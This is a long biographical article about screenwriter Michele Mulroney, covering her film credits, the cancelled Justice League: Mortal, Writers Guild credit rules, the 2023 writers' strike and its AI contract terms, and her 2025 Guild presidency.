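# Michele Mulroney: screenwriter and president of the Writers Guild of America West

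## Screenwriting career and feature credits

Michele Mulroney is a Los Angeles screenwriter who grew up in Britain and writes with her husband, Kieran Mulroney. They wrote and directed the independent film *Paper Man*, wrote the studio sequel *Sherlock Holmes: A Game of Shadows*, and share a story credit on *Power Rangers*. She is also president of the Writers Guild of America West. Writers Guild of America West (2025) announced her election on September 23, 2025.

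The Writers Guild of America West (WGA West) is a Los Angeles-based union of film and television writers. Its thousands of members also work in news, documentaries, animation and digital media. WGA West and a separate union, the Writers Guild of America East, bargain jointly with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the major studios and streaming companies. Their contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), sets the least a studio may pay a writer and the terms on which the writer works. A writer in demand can negotiate a fee above the minimum. The MBA also specifies the forms a screen credit may take, which matter a good deal to a career like Mulroney's.

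### Theatre, script reading and *Wishbone*

Mulroney started in theatre. She graduated from the Royal Central School of Speech & Drama in London, according to *Michele Mulroney*, her official Writers Guild of America West biography. She also wrote, directed and acted in many stage productions in the UK, according to a biography that FilmBooster attributes to Warner Bros.

In her twenties, Mulroney worked in development at a British film and television studio. Development is the stage at which a company finds and reworks scripts before committing to production, and it involves a lot of reading. According to Lee's 2025 Los Angeles Times profile, *The Writers Guild helped bring Kimmel back*, all this reading led her to think, "Maybe I could write one of those things." Her first paid writing was for *Wishbone*, a children's programme on the American public broadcaster PBS about a Jack Russell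 terrier who imagines himself as a character in literary classics. She later turned to film musicals, and her first, *Sunny & Share Love You*, won a soundtrack award at Outfest, a Los Angeles festival of LGBTQ film. She has belonged to the Guild since 2004.

### *Paper Man*

The Mulroneys began *Paper Man* at about the time she joined. Jeff Daniels plays Richard Dunne, a failed novelist with an unhappy wife (Lisa Kudrow) and an imaginary friend from childhood, a superhero (Ryan Reynolds). Dunne hires a local teenager (Emma Stone) as a babysitter, although he has no children. Kieran told the Los Angeles Times that they wanted to write about loneliness without making a dreary film about a man feeling sorry for himself, so they gave Dunne the superhero as someone lively to talk to.

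The script went through two workshops at the Sundance Institute, the organisation for independent film that Robert Redford founded. Mulroney described both in Interview's *Kieran and Michele Mulroney on Sundance, Sherlock, and Paper Man*. At the five-day Screenwriters Lab, established screenwriters and novelists spend hours at a time going through the script with newcomers, who then rewrite it. The Directors Lab takes five weeks, in Utah, and she compared it to a miniature film studio. She and Kieran had a cast, a crew and producers, and they shot, edited and scored pieces of their film while advisers including Redford, Ed Harris and Stanley Tucci stood behind the camera. The advisers then watched the result and critiqued it. She called the experience "sort of life-changing" because it gave her permission to take her own work more seriously.

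The *Paper Man* shoot took 25 days, on a budget that Mulroney put at $4 million. The film opened the 2009 Los Angeles Film Festival, a prominent slot for a first feature. It did not reach cinemas until April 23, 2010, and then only in New York and Los Angeles. Most reviews were poor, and the release earned very little.

Mulroney told Interview that she and her husband, Kieran, wrote *Paper Man* in one room, "elbow-to-elbow", and fought over the keyboard. On other projects they divide the scenes, swap pages and edit each other's work. She said that after enough years they write in one voice, and nobody can tell who wrote which page. Their only rule for settling an argument is that the person with more conviction, or the better idea, wins. Kieran said that they had directed in much the same way, and that it could get ugly when the method broke down. The following year, in Script's *The Husband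 and Wife Team Behind Sherlock Holmes*, Kieran said that Michele wins, while she repeated their rule.

### Studio rewriting and *Justice League: Mortal*

By 2010 the Mulroneys had spent about five years writing for the big studios, mainly Warner Bros., so a small personal film was a departure for them. Michele told Collider that the studio work was "kind of our day job" and that "a lot of uncredited script doctoring is on our resume." Studios hire script doctors to repair other writers' scripts, often shortly before filming.

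It is harder to say which scripts they worked on. *Mr. & Mrs. Smith* comes up most often. Rotten Tomatoes' *Wow, A "Justice League" Movie??* (2007) cites Variety as reporting that their polish of it had impressed people in the business, and Empire called a rewrite of it their most prominent job to date. But *Justice League* (ranthony, 2007), an item on a comic-book film site that also draws on Variety, connects them with the *Mr. & Mrs. Smith* television pilot, not the 2005 film. They may have worked on both. The biography attributed to Warner Bros. adds *Poseidon* and *This Means War*. A studio's publicity is decent evidence that the two were hired, but it doesn't show how much of either script they wrote.

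Their biggest assignment of those years never became a film. On February 23, 2007, Writers Write's *Writers Hired to Pen Justice League Movie* (2007) reported that Warner Bros. had hired them to write a film about the Justice League, the DC Comics superhero team that includes Superman, Batman and Wonder Woman. They had no screen credits at the time. They delivered a first draft by mid-June, and ranthony, citing Variety, reported that the studio's executives liked it.

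The draft later leaked. In it, Batman has compiled secret files on how to disable each of his fellow heroes in case one of them goes bad. A businessman named Maxwell Lord steals the files and uses them against the team with nanotechnology, and the Flash dies stopping him. In *DC Unmade*, a doctoral dissertation on abandoned superhero films, Greene (2024) traces the story to three comics of the early 2000s, *Tower of Babel*, *Sacrifice* and *The OMAC Project*. Den of Geek's *The Justice League Movie You Never Saw* reviewed the 128-page script and found it "a fun, breezy read", faithful to the comics but sometimes as slight as a long cartoon episode. The project appealed to Warner Bros. partly because all the heroes would appear together in one film, and the popular ones could then have films of their own. Marvel was about to build its series in the opposite order, starting with films about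 individual heroes.

George Miller, the Australian director of the *Mad Max* films, took on the project in September 2007, after Jason Reitman had turned it down. He named it *Justice League: Mortal*, cast little-known actors and brought them to Australia for fittings and read-throughs. Shooting was to start in Sydney in February 2008 on a budget of $250 million. The studio put the film on hold in January, announced a move to Vancouver in February and cancelled the film in April.

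The studio gave up on the film two months after the end of a writers' strike that people often blame for the cancellation. The Guild's members were on strike from November 5, 2007, to February 12, 2008, when a production of this size would have been revising its script to suit its cast and locations. As a member, Mulroney could not work on hers. Greene writes that the strike halted all work on the film. Los Angeles Times' *News on 'The Flash' and 'Green Arrow' movies* (2008) quotes an interviewee who also said that the strike had put the film "on hold". In the month the strike ended, the studio still planned to make the film in Canada.

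The loss of a tax rebate explains more of it. Warner Bros. had gone to Australia for a 40 percent rebate, which on $250 million could have been worth as much as $100 million if all the spending had qualified. The Film Finance Corporation, the government body that decided which productions counted as Australian, refused. It never explained its decision publicly, but it probably objected to the American characters, American studio and largely American cast. Simon Whipp of the Australian actors' union said at the time that the public would see it as an American film. Miller told Den of Geek years later that the board "struck it down by one vote" and that the strike then ended the project. His order of events does not quite fit, since the strike had begun in November and Greene dates the refusal to early 2008.

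Greene mostly blames Miller. In the 1980s, a generous Australian tax scheme had paid for a boom in films made with foreign money, including Miller's second *Mad Max*. Greene argues that Miller sought the same kind of deal in 2007 without noticing that officials had turned against it. Shooting in Australia had also become more expensive for Hollywood, because the Australian dollar had risen from around 60 American cents to near parity.

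Warner Bros. also had another Batman, Christian Bale, who was playing the part in Christopher Nolan's films. Bale said publicly that *Justice League* should come out after his third one. Adam Brody, whom Miller had cast as the Flash, believed that the studio did not want several Batmen in circulation at once. Greene also gives a lot of weight to fans who disliked the unknown cast, and at one point calls the casting perhaps the most consequential mistake. The evidence for this is mostly angry reactions to news stories, which seem a weak reason to abandon a film whose costumes were already built. *Iron Man* and *The Dark Knight*, the hits that led Warner Bros. to rethink its superhero films, both opened after April 2008, too late to explain why *Mortal* was abandoned, though they can explain why nobody revived it. The most likely explanation is that the strike made the film miss its starting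 date, and the studio had little reason to set another without the rebate and with a competing Batman series under way.

### *Sherlock Holmes: A Game of Shadows*

Losing the film did not hurt the Mulroneys' standing at Warner Bros., which approached them to write the sequel to Guy Ritchie's *Sherlock Holmes* (2009). They started on it after Ritchie had finished shooting the first film but before its release. Mulroney had grown up with Arthur Conan Doyle's stories. She told Collider that writing for Holmes and Watson was "the same exact process" as writing *Paper Man*, a matter of story, characters and dialogue, with a tiny bit more pressure. According to Kieran, the studio usually responds to their first drafts by asking them to cut $30 million to $50 million worth of action.

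Los Angeles Times' *‘Sherlock Holmes’ sequel could be shot in 3-D* reported in April 2010 that the Mulroneys were about to hand in a draft and that the studio was discussing shooting in 3-D. Some admirers of the books had complained that the first film turned Holmes into an action hero. The Mulroneys planned to continue in that direction and thought Conan Doyle's books supported them, since his Holmes, as Kieran pointed out, was a brawler with martial arts training. They also had to plot backwards from the solution, as a Holmes story requires. In the Script interview, the pair said that Ritchie and his star, Robert Downey Jr., had given them full permission to refuse a note if they could not see how to make it work, a freedom that writers of expensive sequels can't count on.

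The film opened in the United States on December 16, 2011. Its credit reads "Written by Michele Mulroney & Kieran Mulroney", which means the Guild recognised that they wrote both the story and the screenplay. Reviews were mixed, but the film grossed more than $500 million worldwide, making it by far their most successful credited work.

### *Power Rangers* and what a credit is worth

Mulroney shares a story credit, not a screenplay credit, on *Power Rangers*, Dean Israelite's 2017 film of the children's television series. SciFi Japan credits the screenplay to John Gatins and the story to Matt Sazama & Burk Sharpless and Michele Mulroney & Kieran Mulroney. The American Film Institute's catalogue entry for the film also lists the Mulroneys under "Story by". Short accounts of her career, including her Guild biography, say more broadly that she co-wrote the film.

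The ampersands and the word "and" in that line have different meanings. On its form for proposing credits, Writers Guild of America West tells companies to put an ampersand between the members of a genuine writing team, meaning writers whom a studio hires as one unit and who share a fee. The word "and" separates writers who did not work as a team. The *Theatrical Credits Procedures Guide* from Writers Guild of America East uses the same terms for this distinction. The four names on the story of *Power Rangers* therefore stand for two teams, and the Mulroneys did not write as a team with Sazama and Sharpless.

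The Writers Guild of America West's *Screen Credits Manual* counts a writing team as a single writer for credit purposes. This suits a couple who say that nobody can tell their pages apart, since the Guild doesn't need to work out which of them wrote what. If one member of a team writes something alone, the Guild assesses that material separately, and the member can earn an individual credit as well as one with the team.

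A writer's professional status depends on "the quality and number" of the scripts and stories that bear the writer's name, according to the preface to the 2010 edition of the Writers Guild of America West's *Screen Credits Manual*. Credits also determine who receives residuals, the payments that follow when a studio sells a film to television, on disc or to a streaming service. An uncredited writer, such as a script doctor, gets the original fee but no residuals, however much of the dialogue they wrote. A writer who revises someone else's script generally has to contribute more than a third of the final screenplay to share the credit for it, or half if the script was an original.

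A writer's share of the residuals then depends on the form of the credit. When a theatrical film has separate screenplay and story credits, the screenplay ordinarily earns 75 percent of the writers' residuals and the story 25 percent. For *Power Rangers*, that would give Gatins 75 percent and each of the two story teams 12.5 percent, or 6.25 percent for Michele Mulroney. *A Game of Shadows* has a single "written by" credit shared by one team, so she and Kieran divide all of the writers' residuals.

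*Power Rangers* opened on March 24, 2017, and grossed $85.3 million in the United States, according to Rotten Tomatoes. The fan encyclopedia entry RangerWiki's *Power Rangers (2017)* puts the worldwide total at just over $142 million and calls the film a box office disappointment. That description is fair, since the film cost about $100 million to make and cinemas keep roughly half of ticket sales. Critics were divided, and no sequel followed.

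### Projects in development

Mulroney has had no new feature credit since. Her Writers Guild of America West biography lists five current projects, *Blockbuster*, *Fox Hills*, *Second You*, *Land of the Lost* and *Big Thunder Mountain*, along with two half-hour television comedies.

*Big Thunder Mountain*, a Disney film based on the runaway mine train ride at the company's theme parks, is the best documented. Deadline reported that the Mulroneys were writing the script, that the directing duo Bert & Bertie were in negotiations, and that the production companies LuckyChap and Scott Free were producing. Disney Wiki, a fan-written site, dates the report to August 2022 and still describes the film as upcoming. Disney has announced neither a cast nor a release date.

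*Land of the Lost* shares its title with a 1974 television series about a family stranded among dinosaurs. Netflix and Legendary Television are developing a new version, which was at a very early stage in June 2025, according to Kidscreen's *Netflix brings Land of the Lost back from extinction*. JoBlo's *Netflix opens a portal to a Land of the Lost series reboot* added that the producers were still looking for a writer. The Mulroneys may since have been hired to write it, but neither Netflix nor Legendary has announced this. The biography gives no studio, format or date for the other three titles.

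In 2010 the Mulroneys told Interview magazine that they were writing a screenplay for Ron Howard, based on a story they had been developing with him for about five years. Michele Mulroney's biography does not mention the project.

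## Guild board, officer posts and the 2023 strike

Mulroney had belonged to the Guild for 13 years when its members first elected her to the board of directors in 2017. They elected her secretary-treasurer in 2019 and vice president in 2021, and re-elected her vice president in 2023. Her Guild biography lists only the vice presidency. Lee credits her with four terms on the board and six years as an officer, which matches the election results if her three two-year terms as an officer also count as board terms.

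### The board and the screenwriters' complaints

Mulroney finished seventh in the 2017 race for eight board seats, with 1,284 votes, according to *WGAW 2017 Officers & Board Of Directors Election Results* (2017). She chaired the Guild's new subcommittee on screenwriting with John August, a screenwriter who joined the board at the same election. After a series of lunches with members and a long survey, the subcommittee settled on three complaints: screenwriters were doing unpaid revisions, studios were offering one-step deals, which pay for a single draft and guarantee no further work, and payment often came late.

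The Guild took these complaints to the heads of Paramount, Sony, Warner Bros., Universal and Disney, and started No Writing Left Behind, a campaign against free work. In a letter to members before the 2019 election, August wrote that Mulroney "deserves the lion's share of the credit" for the subcommittee's achievements. He was recommending her for office, but he was also giving her credit for a project they had run together, so his praise is probably credible.

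### The dispute with the talent agencies

That election took place during a fight between the Guild and Hollywood's talent agencies. An agent normally takes 10 percent of what a writer earns, but on many shows the big agencies collected packaging fees directly from the studios. The Guild objected that this gave agents less reason to push for a writer's pay. Some agencies also had a stake in production companies, so they could be both a writer's representative and employer.

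In March 2019, according to the Writers Guild of America's timeline of the dispute, 95.3 percent of voting members backed a code of conduct that banned both practices. The largest agencies refused to sign it, and in April more than 7,000 writers fired their agents.

Mulroney sat on the committee that negotiated with the agencies. A letter to members from the Writers Guild of America names Chris Keyser, David Shore and Meredith Stiehm as its co-chairs. Her most visible job involved an online platform that the Guild opened in July 2019 to help writers without agents find work. Writers could use it to apply for open assignments and ask producers for meetings, and more than 600 producers and companies had registered by the time it opened. The Writers Guild of America's *The Truth About Agency Studios* includes a presentation of the platform by Mulroney and fellow board member Angelina Burnett.

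Many people treated the September 2019 election as a referendum on the campaign. Phyllis Nagy challenged David Goodman, the president who had led it. Nagy's supporters also backed Nick Jones Jr. for secretary-treasurer, while the Guild's nominating committees backed Mulroney, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WGA West President David Goodman easily reelected as union spars over agency* (2019). Mulroney won 4,164 votes to 1,256 for Jones and 203 for Evette Vargas. The Writers Guild of America West (2019) put turnout at 58 percent of eligible members, with more than twice as many ballots as in any earlier Guild election.

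The last of the big agencies, WME, signed in February 2021. The agreements capped agencies' stakes in production companies and ended packaging for Guild-covered work after June 30, 2022.

### Chairing the 2020 talks and becoming vice president

Mulroney's most senior bargaining role before her presidency was in 2020, when she co-chaired the MBA negotiating committee with Shawn Ryan and Betsy Thomas. Writers Guild of America's *WGA Announces 2020 MBA Negotiating Committee* lists David Young, the executive director of WGA West, as chief negotiator. The talks took place during the pandemic and ended without a strike. In *2020 Co-Chairs Statement of Support*, Mulroney, Ryan and Thomas (2020) recommended the contract, citing new money for the pension plan and paid parental leave that writers could carry from one job to the next.

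Mulroney ran unopposed for vice president in 2021 and received 2,686 votes from 2,975 ballots, according to the Writers Guild of America West's *WGAW Announces 2021 Officers and Board of Directors Election Results* (2021). Stiehm, creator of the police series *Cold Case*, became president, and Thomas became secretary-treasurer. Both also ran unopposed.

### What the two sides wanted in 2023

The 2020 contract expired on May 1, 2023. The Guild argued that changes in the business, above all streaming, were lowering writers' pay and making their jobs shorter and less secure. It wanted higher minimums, a minimum number of writers on each series, residuals that rose with a programme's audience, and limits on AI. The two sides were still far apart on the contract's last day, as the comparison in Writers Guild of America's *WGA Negotiations* (2023) shows.

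| Issue | Guild demand, May 1 | Studio offer, May 1 | Agreement, September 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rises in minimum pay | 6, 5 and 5 percent | 4, 3 and 2 percent | 5, 4 and 3.5 percent for most minimums |
| Writers on a series after a studio orders it | One per episode up to six, then one for every two more, to a maximum of 12 | None | Three to six, depending on the number of episodes |
| Streaming pay tied to audience | A new residual on top of the fixed one | None | A bonus of half the fixed residual if a fifth of US subscribers watch within 90 days |
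| Second paid step for screenwriters | For fees under 250 percent of the minimum | Meetings to educate executives about free work | For fees up to 200 percent of the minimum |
| AI | No AI writing or rewriting, no AI source material, no training on Guild-covered work | Annual meetings about technology | Protection for pay and credit, with training left open |
| Guild's estimate of yearly value | $429 million | $86 million | $233 million |

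The talks broke down on May 1, and the strike began the next day. The studios publicly argued that they were earning less than before and could not pay writers according to older business models. The Guild answered that its demands would cost each company less than 1 percent of its annual revenue. By late August, the Writers Guild of America's *Negotiations Update* (2023) put the yearly cost at $72 million for Disney (0.088 percent of revenue) and $65 million for Netflix (0.206 percent). Comparing the cost with revenue can make it look more affordable than it is, since a company can have large sales and little profit. Even so, with sums this small, it is hard to believe that cost alone kept the studios from agreeing.

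### Mulroney's part in the strike

Mulroney had a less central role in the 2023 negotiations than in those of 2020. Writers Guild of America's *WGA Announces 2023 MBA Negotiating Committee* lists 30 members, with Keyser and Goodman as co-chairs. Stiehm and Mulroney were on the committee because of their posts as president and vice president. The Guild had again chosen Young as chief negotiator, but he went on medical leave before the talks opened on March 20. Ellen Stutzman, the assistant executive director, replaced him, according to *WGAW Executive Director David Young Goes on Medical Leave*.

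Stutzman dealt directly with Carol Lombardini, the president of the AMPTP. When they met in early August, Stutzman told her that a settlement would also have to cover problems the strike had caused, such as writers losing their health insurance, according to the Writers Guild of America's *Negotiations Update* (2023). Henerson (2026), in *Answering the Call to Serve*, credits Keyser and Goodman with leading the committee through the negotiations, the strike and the ratification.

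News reports have given Mulroney a larger role. TheWrap's *Michele Mulroney to Become Next WGA West President After Running Unopposed* (2025) credits her and Stiehm with leading the union through the strike alongside the leaders of WGA East. That is fair, since they were its two highest elected officers. TheWrap's *WGA West Names Officers, Board Members After 2025 Elections* (2025) also calls her a key negotiator, which is less precise because she neither chaired the committee nor spoke for it in negotiations. Her clearest individual contribution was making the Guild's case in public.

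In the third week of the strike, Mulroney told KCRW in *WGA is prepared for ‘deep strike’ if necessary, says guild VP* (2023) that the Guild was not telling the studios to keep AI out of their process. It wanted protection for its members so that "AI doesn't replace writers in fundamental ways". She thought such replacement would be bad for creativity and for the business. She also said that the industry was producing more content than ever, whatever the business model, and that both sides would gain by keeping a system that had worked for a long time. She called a strike "always a last resort" but sometimes necessary.

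Mulroney's position on AI was compatible with the Guild's formal demand, though she made it sound milder. The Guild was asking for a ban on AI writing and rewriting scripts, which would still have let studios use AI for other work. Her quoted remarks do not mention the demand to stop AI companies and studios from training systems on writers' scripts. The AMPTP told KCRW that it would not comment during negotiations. Its negotiating position had not changed since May 1, when it rejected the Guild's AI proposal and offered yearly meetings.

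### From the August offer to the settlement

The studios changed their position on AI during the summer. In an August 11 offer, which AMPTP (2023) published on August 22, they accepted that AI was not a writer and that AI-written material should not reduce a writer's pay or credit. The studios said this gave writers more protection than they would have if given a script by a British writer working outside the MBA. The comparison is accurate but omits that a studio has to find and pay a British writer, while it can generate a draft with AI for almost nothing.

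The Guild's negotiators replied that the offer was "neither nothing, nor nearly enough". Each side then blamed the other for the delay. The Guild told members on September 8 that the AMPTP had made only one proposal in 130 days. In its chronology, AMPTP (2023) listed a revised AI proposal on August 17 and further compromises on August 18, and complained that the Guild had not answered them.

Members voted on their officers during the strike. The result came on September 19, a day before talks were due to resume, according to TheWrap's *Meredith Stiehm Easily Reelected as WGA West President* (2023). Mulroney beat Isaac Gómez by 3,235 votes to 411, and Stiehm won by a similar margin. Members kept their leaders after twenty weeks without pay, but turnout fell. Writers Guild of America West (2023) counted 3,783 ballots, about two thirds of the 2019 total.

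The two sides reached their agreement within a week, and writers could return to work on September 27, after 148 days on strike (DLA Piper, 2023). Members ratified the contract that autumn. According to the Guild's figures, the studios added $147 million a year to their May offer, and the Guild gave up $196 million of its demands.

### The AI terms

Article 72 of the 2023 contract sets out the AI terms, and the Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2023 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2023) contains their full wording. The article mainly concerns generative AI, which learns patterns from data and produces new content, including text.

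Under the first term, AI is not a person and so cannot be a writer. Nothing it writes counts as literary material, the contract's name for the scripts, treatments and outlines on which pay and credit depend. A studio may still generate a screenplay with AI, but it cannot treat the result as the work of an earlier writer. The term is therefore a definition, although the wording in the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA*, "AI can't write or rewrite literary material", sounds like a ban.

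When a studio tells a writer to work from an unpublished AI text, the text does not count as assigned material, so the studio cannot use it to lower the fee. It also does not count as source material, the term for an existing work, such as a novel, that a script adapts, so it cannot weaken the writer's credit. The writer keeps any separated rights, a group of rights and payments that go to the author of an original story, including payments for sequels. Studios promised not to publish AI text to get around these rules, for example by putting an AI-written story online and then calling it source material.

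A studio must disclose that such a text came from AI. According to the Guild's summary, this duty covers any material a studio gives a writer, but under the contract's wording it applies to AI material that the writer must use as the basis for a script.

Writers may use AI if the studio consents and they follow its policies. What they write with it still counts as literary material, so they keep their fee and credit. The studio can refuse, for instance because AI text might weaken its copyright in the film. It cannot make a writer use a program such as ChatGPT to write a script, though it can require the use of software that checks for plagiarism. The studios also agreed to meet the Guild at least twice a year, if the Guild asks, to discuss their current and planned use of AI.

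#### A writer with an AI draft

Suppose that in early 2024 a studio used AI to generate a complete screenplay for a film costing more than $5 million, then asked a writer to rewrite it. Because the AI draft did not count as assigned material, the studio would have owed the writer the minimum for a new screenplay, $95,951, and another $21,328 for starting without an assigned story. The total of $117,279 was almost three times the minimum for a rewrite, which was $42,653 according to the Writers Guild of America's *Schedule of Minimums*.

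For credit purposes, this person was the film's first writer. If the studio then hired someone else to revise the script, the second writer could receive the ordinary rewrite minimum, and would either share the credit with the first or receive none. The AI draft could not receive credit, so it could not reduce the first writer's share of residuals, which follow the credits.

This removes the most obvious reason to start with an AI draft, which is to hire a writer at the lower rate. A studio might still hope that an AI draft would save it a few rounds of revision. Article 72 protects a writer whom the studio hires but does not require the studio to hire one, which is less than Mulroney asked for in May, when she spoke of AI not replacing writers.

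#### Training

The Guild did not get the ban it sought on training AI with writers' scripts. Both sides reserved their rights, so a writer who has kept certain rights in a script, or the Guild on that writer's behalf, can still argue that training on it is unlawful or breaches the contract, and a studio can argue the opposite. Perkins Coie, a law firm, concluded that the agreement did not address the training question, and Good Morning America (2023) reported that it did not prohibit such training.

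In December 2024, while Mulroney was vice president, the Guild wrote to the chief executives of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery, urging them to stop the use of writers' work to train AI, according to Writers Guild of America West's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Guild did not get a rule on licensing scripts for training until the 2026 contract.

### Gains for screenwriters and writing teams

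Two of the complaints that Mulroney's subcommittee had identified, one-step deals and late payment, led to new rules in 2023. A studio that hires a writer for a first draft now has to pay for a rewrite as well, unless the writer's fee is more than twice the minimum. In the first year, that limit was $191,902 for an adaptation without a treatment on a film costing $5 million or more. A writer with a second paid step coming can more easily refuse unpaid changes to the first draft. First drafts account for more than half of the nearly 800 deals in the Writers Guild of America East's *Screen Compensation Guide* (2025).

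Screenwriters under the same pay limit also get their money sooner. The studio pays half the fee when they start. The old minimum advance was a tenth of the fee or a week's pay, whichever was more. If they have not delivered after nine weeks, they can invoice for another quarter, and the rest is due on delivery.

Minimum pay for a story and script also rose by 18 percent, to $100,000, for streaming films of at least 96 minutes with budgets of $30 million or more. Three years of residuals for these films on the largest services rose from $144,993 to $216,000. The Guild had wanted full cinema terms for every streaming film with a budget of $12 million or more.

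The change to pension and health contributions most directly affects a couple like the Mulroneys. Studios pay a percentage of a writer's earnings into each fund, up to a ceiling for each project. Two writers working as a team used to share one ceiling, but each now has a full ceiling of $225,000 for the pension and $250,000 for health. Writers Guild of America's *2023 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* (2023) gives the example of a pair earning $400,000 for a screenplay. The studio now makes health contributions on each writer's full $200,000 share, instead of on $125,000 each under the old rule. At the 2023 rate of 11.5 percent, this raises the contribution from $14,375 to $23,000 per writer.

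## Election as president, the Disney-OpenAI deal and the staff strike

Mulroney was elected president of WGA West unopposed in September 2025, succeeding Meredith Stiehm. In June, the Guild's nominating committees had named two candidates each for vice president and secretary-treasurer, but only Mulroney for president. A challenger needed 25 signatures by July 23, according to Writers Guild of America West (2025), but none came forward. Travis Donnelly, a writer on the CBS series *Tracker*, became vice president, and the television producer Peter Murrieta became secretary-treasurer.

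### The vote

Mulroney received 2,241 votes, 87 percent of the 2,567 valid ballots. The other 13 percent is weak evidence of opposition, because members skipped the contested races at about the same rate. The guild's published count shows 310 ballots with no vote for vice president and 347 with none for secretary-treasurer. Mulroney received 90 percent when she ran unopposed for vice president in 2021.

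Particle.news' *Michele Mulroney Elected WGA West President in Low-Turnout Vote* highlighted a fall in turnout of more than 32 percent since 2023, when members voted in the twentieth week of a strike. The 2025 figure looks fairly normal compared with the 2,527 ballots cast in 2022, according to Writers Guild of America West (2022), and the 2,408 cast in 2024, according to Writers Guild of America West's *WGAW Announces Results of 2024 Board of Directors Election* (2024). However, members did not elect officers in either of those years. In 2021, when they did, 2,975 members voted even though all three officers ran unopposed.

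Nobody with a following in the Guild wanted the job enough to run against Mulroney, so the result doesn't show how members would have chosen between her and a rival with other ideas about AI or strikes. Only about a fifth of the Guild's 11,000 members voted for her. Her lopsided win in the contested 2023 race is better evidence of support, although members may have been reluctant to change leaders during a strike.

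### Free work, health costs and production abroad

According to Particle.news, Mulroney's priorities were protecting the writers' health plan and stopping free work, the unpaid revisions her subcommittee had raised with the studios eight years earlier. The second paid step in the 2023 contract had not ended the problem. The Writers Guild of America West's *Fight Back Against Free Work* still says that every writer in the industry knows what it is like to be asked for free work.

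Mulroney told Lee that the studios had strained the health plan by cutting production and employment, and that she would look to them to help repair it. Asked whether members had any appetite for another strike, she said it was "way too early to speculate about that", but that they would fight when they had to.

She was also worried about production leaving California. Studios were moving films and series to Britain and other countries with large financial incentives, and some workers had left the state to look for jobs. The Guild and other unions had lobbied for more film and television tax credits, and California raised its yearly funding for them from $330 million to $750 million. Mulroney called the increase "a real bright spot" and wanted federal help as well. She would not comment on President Trump's threat of a 100 percent tariff on films made abroad. She had seen how incentives can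 affect a production when Australia refused *Justice League: Mortal* a rebate.

### Jimmy Kimmel, free speech and mergers

On the day Mulroney won, the Guild also had a victory when ABC brought back *Jimmy Kimmel Live!*, a late-night comedy programme whose writers belong to the Guild. ABC, which Disney owns, had suspended it in mid-September 2025 over remarks in one of Kimmel's monologues. The two Writers Guilds issued a joint statement on September 17, according to the Writers Guild of America West's *Press Room*, and writers protested for days. Mulroney called the programme's return a parting gift to Stiehm, who had been president during the protests, and told Lee that the Guild was still watching the situation. The protests added to the pressure on ABC, but it is unclear how much they influenced its decision.

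On October 18 she returned to the subject at a No Kings demonstration against the Trump administration in downtown Los Angeles, speaking from the back of a flatbed truck. Written By's *Taking It to the Streets* (2025) printed the speech in full. Mulroney said the administration was using "every tool in their arsenal to silence voices of dissent". She cited the suspension of Kimmel, the cancellation of *The Late Show with Stephen Colbert* in July, and Trump's calls to cancel Seth Meyers and Jimmy Fallon. She also criticised Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the agency that licenses broadcasters.

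Mulroney connected this with media ownership. She argued that because a few companies control what Americans watch, the administration can use them to impose a single account of events. She also said that "mega corporations" had pushed for a pro-business administration to consolidate their control, and that free speech had suffered as a result. Her examples support the first argument better than the second. Trump's demands were public, but she gave no evidence of what the companies had wanted from the administration. Colbert lost his programme after commenting on a settlement between Trump and Paramount, the owner of CBS. The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove why he lost it.

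By December she was opposing Netflix's purchase of the studio and streaming businesses of Warner Bros., the Mulroneys' main employer for years. Netflix had won the bidding with an offer of $82.7 billion, and Paramount had answered with a hostile bid for the whole company. In The Ankler's *WGA Prez’ Dire Warning on Netflix-WB*, Mulroney said the sale had not been inevitable and that Disney's purchase of Fox had not led to more work for writers. She also feared for residuals. A company that owns both a studio and a streaming service can license the studio's films to itself, and if it sets a low price, writers whose residuals are a percentage of that price get less. The Guild was taking its objections to Congress and state attorneys general. She advised members who were short of work to "be entrepreneurial" and not wait around.

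### Why the Guild wants studios to sue

In 2023 Mulroney had talked about AI mainly as something that might replace writers, but when she spoke to Lee in the autumn of 2025 she talked about the use of writers' work to train it. She was glad that some studios had "come off the sidelines" and sued AI companies that were "stealing our members' work to build their models". Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had taken legal action that year. She expected writers to be dealing with AI "for the rest of our lives".

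Mulroney was continuing a policy that predated her presidency. The Guild had written to seven chief executives in December 2024, and Stiehm called for lawsuits at its awards ceremony the following February, according to *WGA West President Meredith Stiehm Calls on Studios to Sue AI Companies* (2025). The Guild's accusation of "stealing" is legally disputed. AI companies generally argue that fair use, an exception in American copyright law, lets them train on existing works without permission.

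The Guild has to press the studios because, according to its magazine *Written By*, the companies own the copyright. When a studio hires someone to write a script, American law normally treats the studio as the author, and a writer who sells a finished script usually signs the copyright over. Generally, only the copyright owner can sue for infringement. Writers have contractual rights to fees, credits and residuals, but these bind the studio, not an AI company that never signed the contract. If an AI company copied the script of *A Game of Shadows*, Warner Bros. could sue, but the Mulroneys probably could not.

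This makes the Guild dependent on companies whose interests differ from its own. A studio that wins a copyright case keeps the damages unless its contract with writers gives them a share. It may also prefer to sell permission rather than go to court.

The Guild can find out more directly how the studios themselves use AI, because the 2023 contract obliges them to discuss it. Written By reported that the Guild had met each major studio separately and had so far seen no evidence that they were using AI to generate written material or assigning writers to work with such material. This is fairly good evidence that studios weren't making such assignments, because they have to disclose them and writers can report them to the Guild. How executives use AI before hiring a writer is harder to check, because the Guild has to rely largely on their own accounts.

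Board members John Rogers and Deric Hughes chair the committee that collects writers' experiences with AI. Rogers spoke more harshly about the studios than Mulroney had with Lee, saying they would "take every opportunity to underpay us" if writers let down their guard. Written By also advised writers to refuse AI transcription in Zoom pitches, since a transcript would give the company written material without paying for it. The Guild has endorsed a federal bill that would require AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on.

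### Disney's licence to OpenAI

On December 11, 2025, Disney agreed to let OpenAI use hundreds of its characters in Sora, a program that generates short videos from written instructions. The licence was to last three years, and Disney planned to show a selection of users' videos on its streaming service, Disney+. TheWrap's *Unions Raise Flag on Disney-OpenAI Deal’s Infringement Concerns* reported that the deal covered animated, masked and creature characters, such as Spider-Man and Darth Vader. It excluded characters that show an actor's recognisable face. Disney would also take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI.

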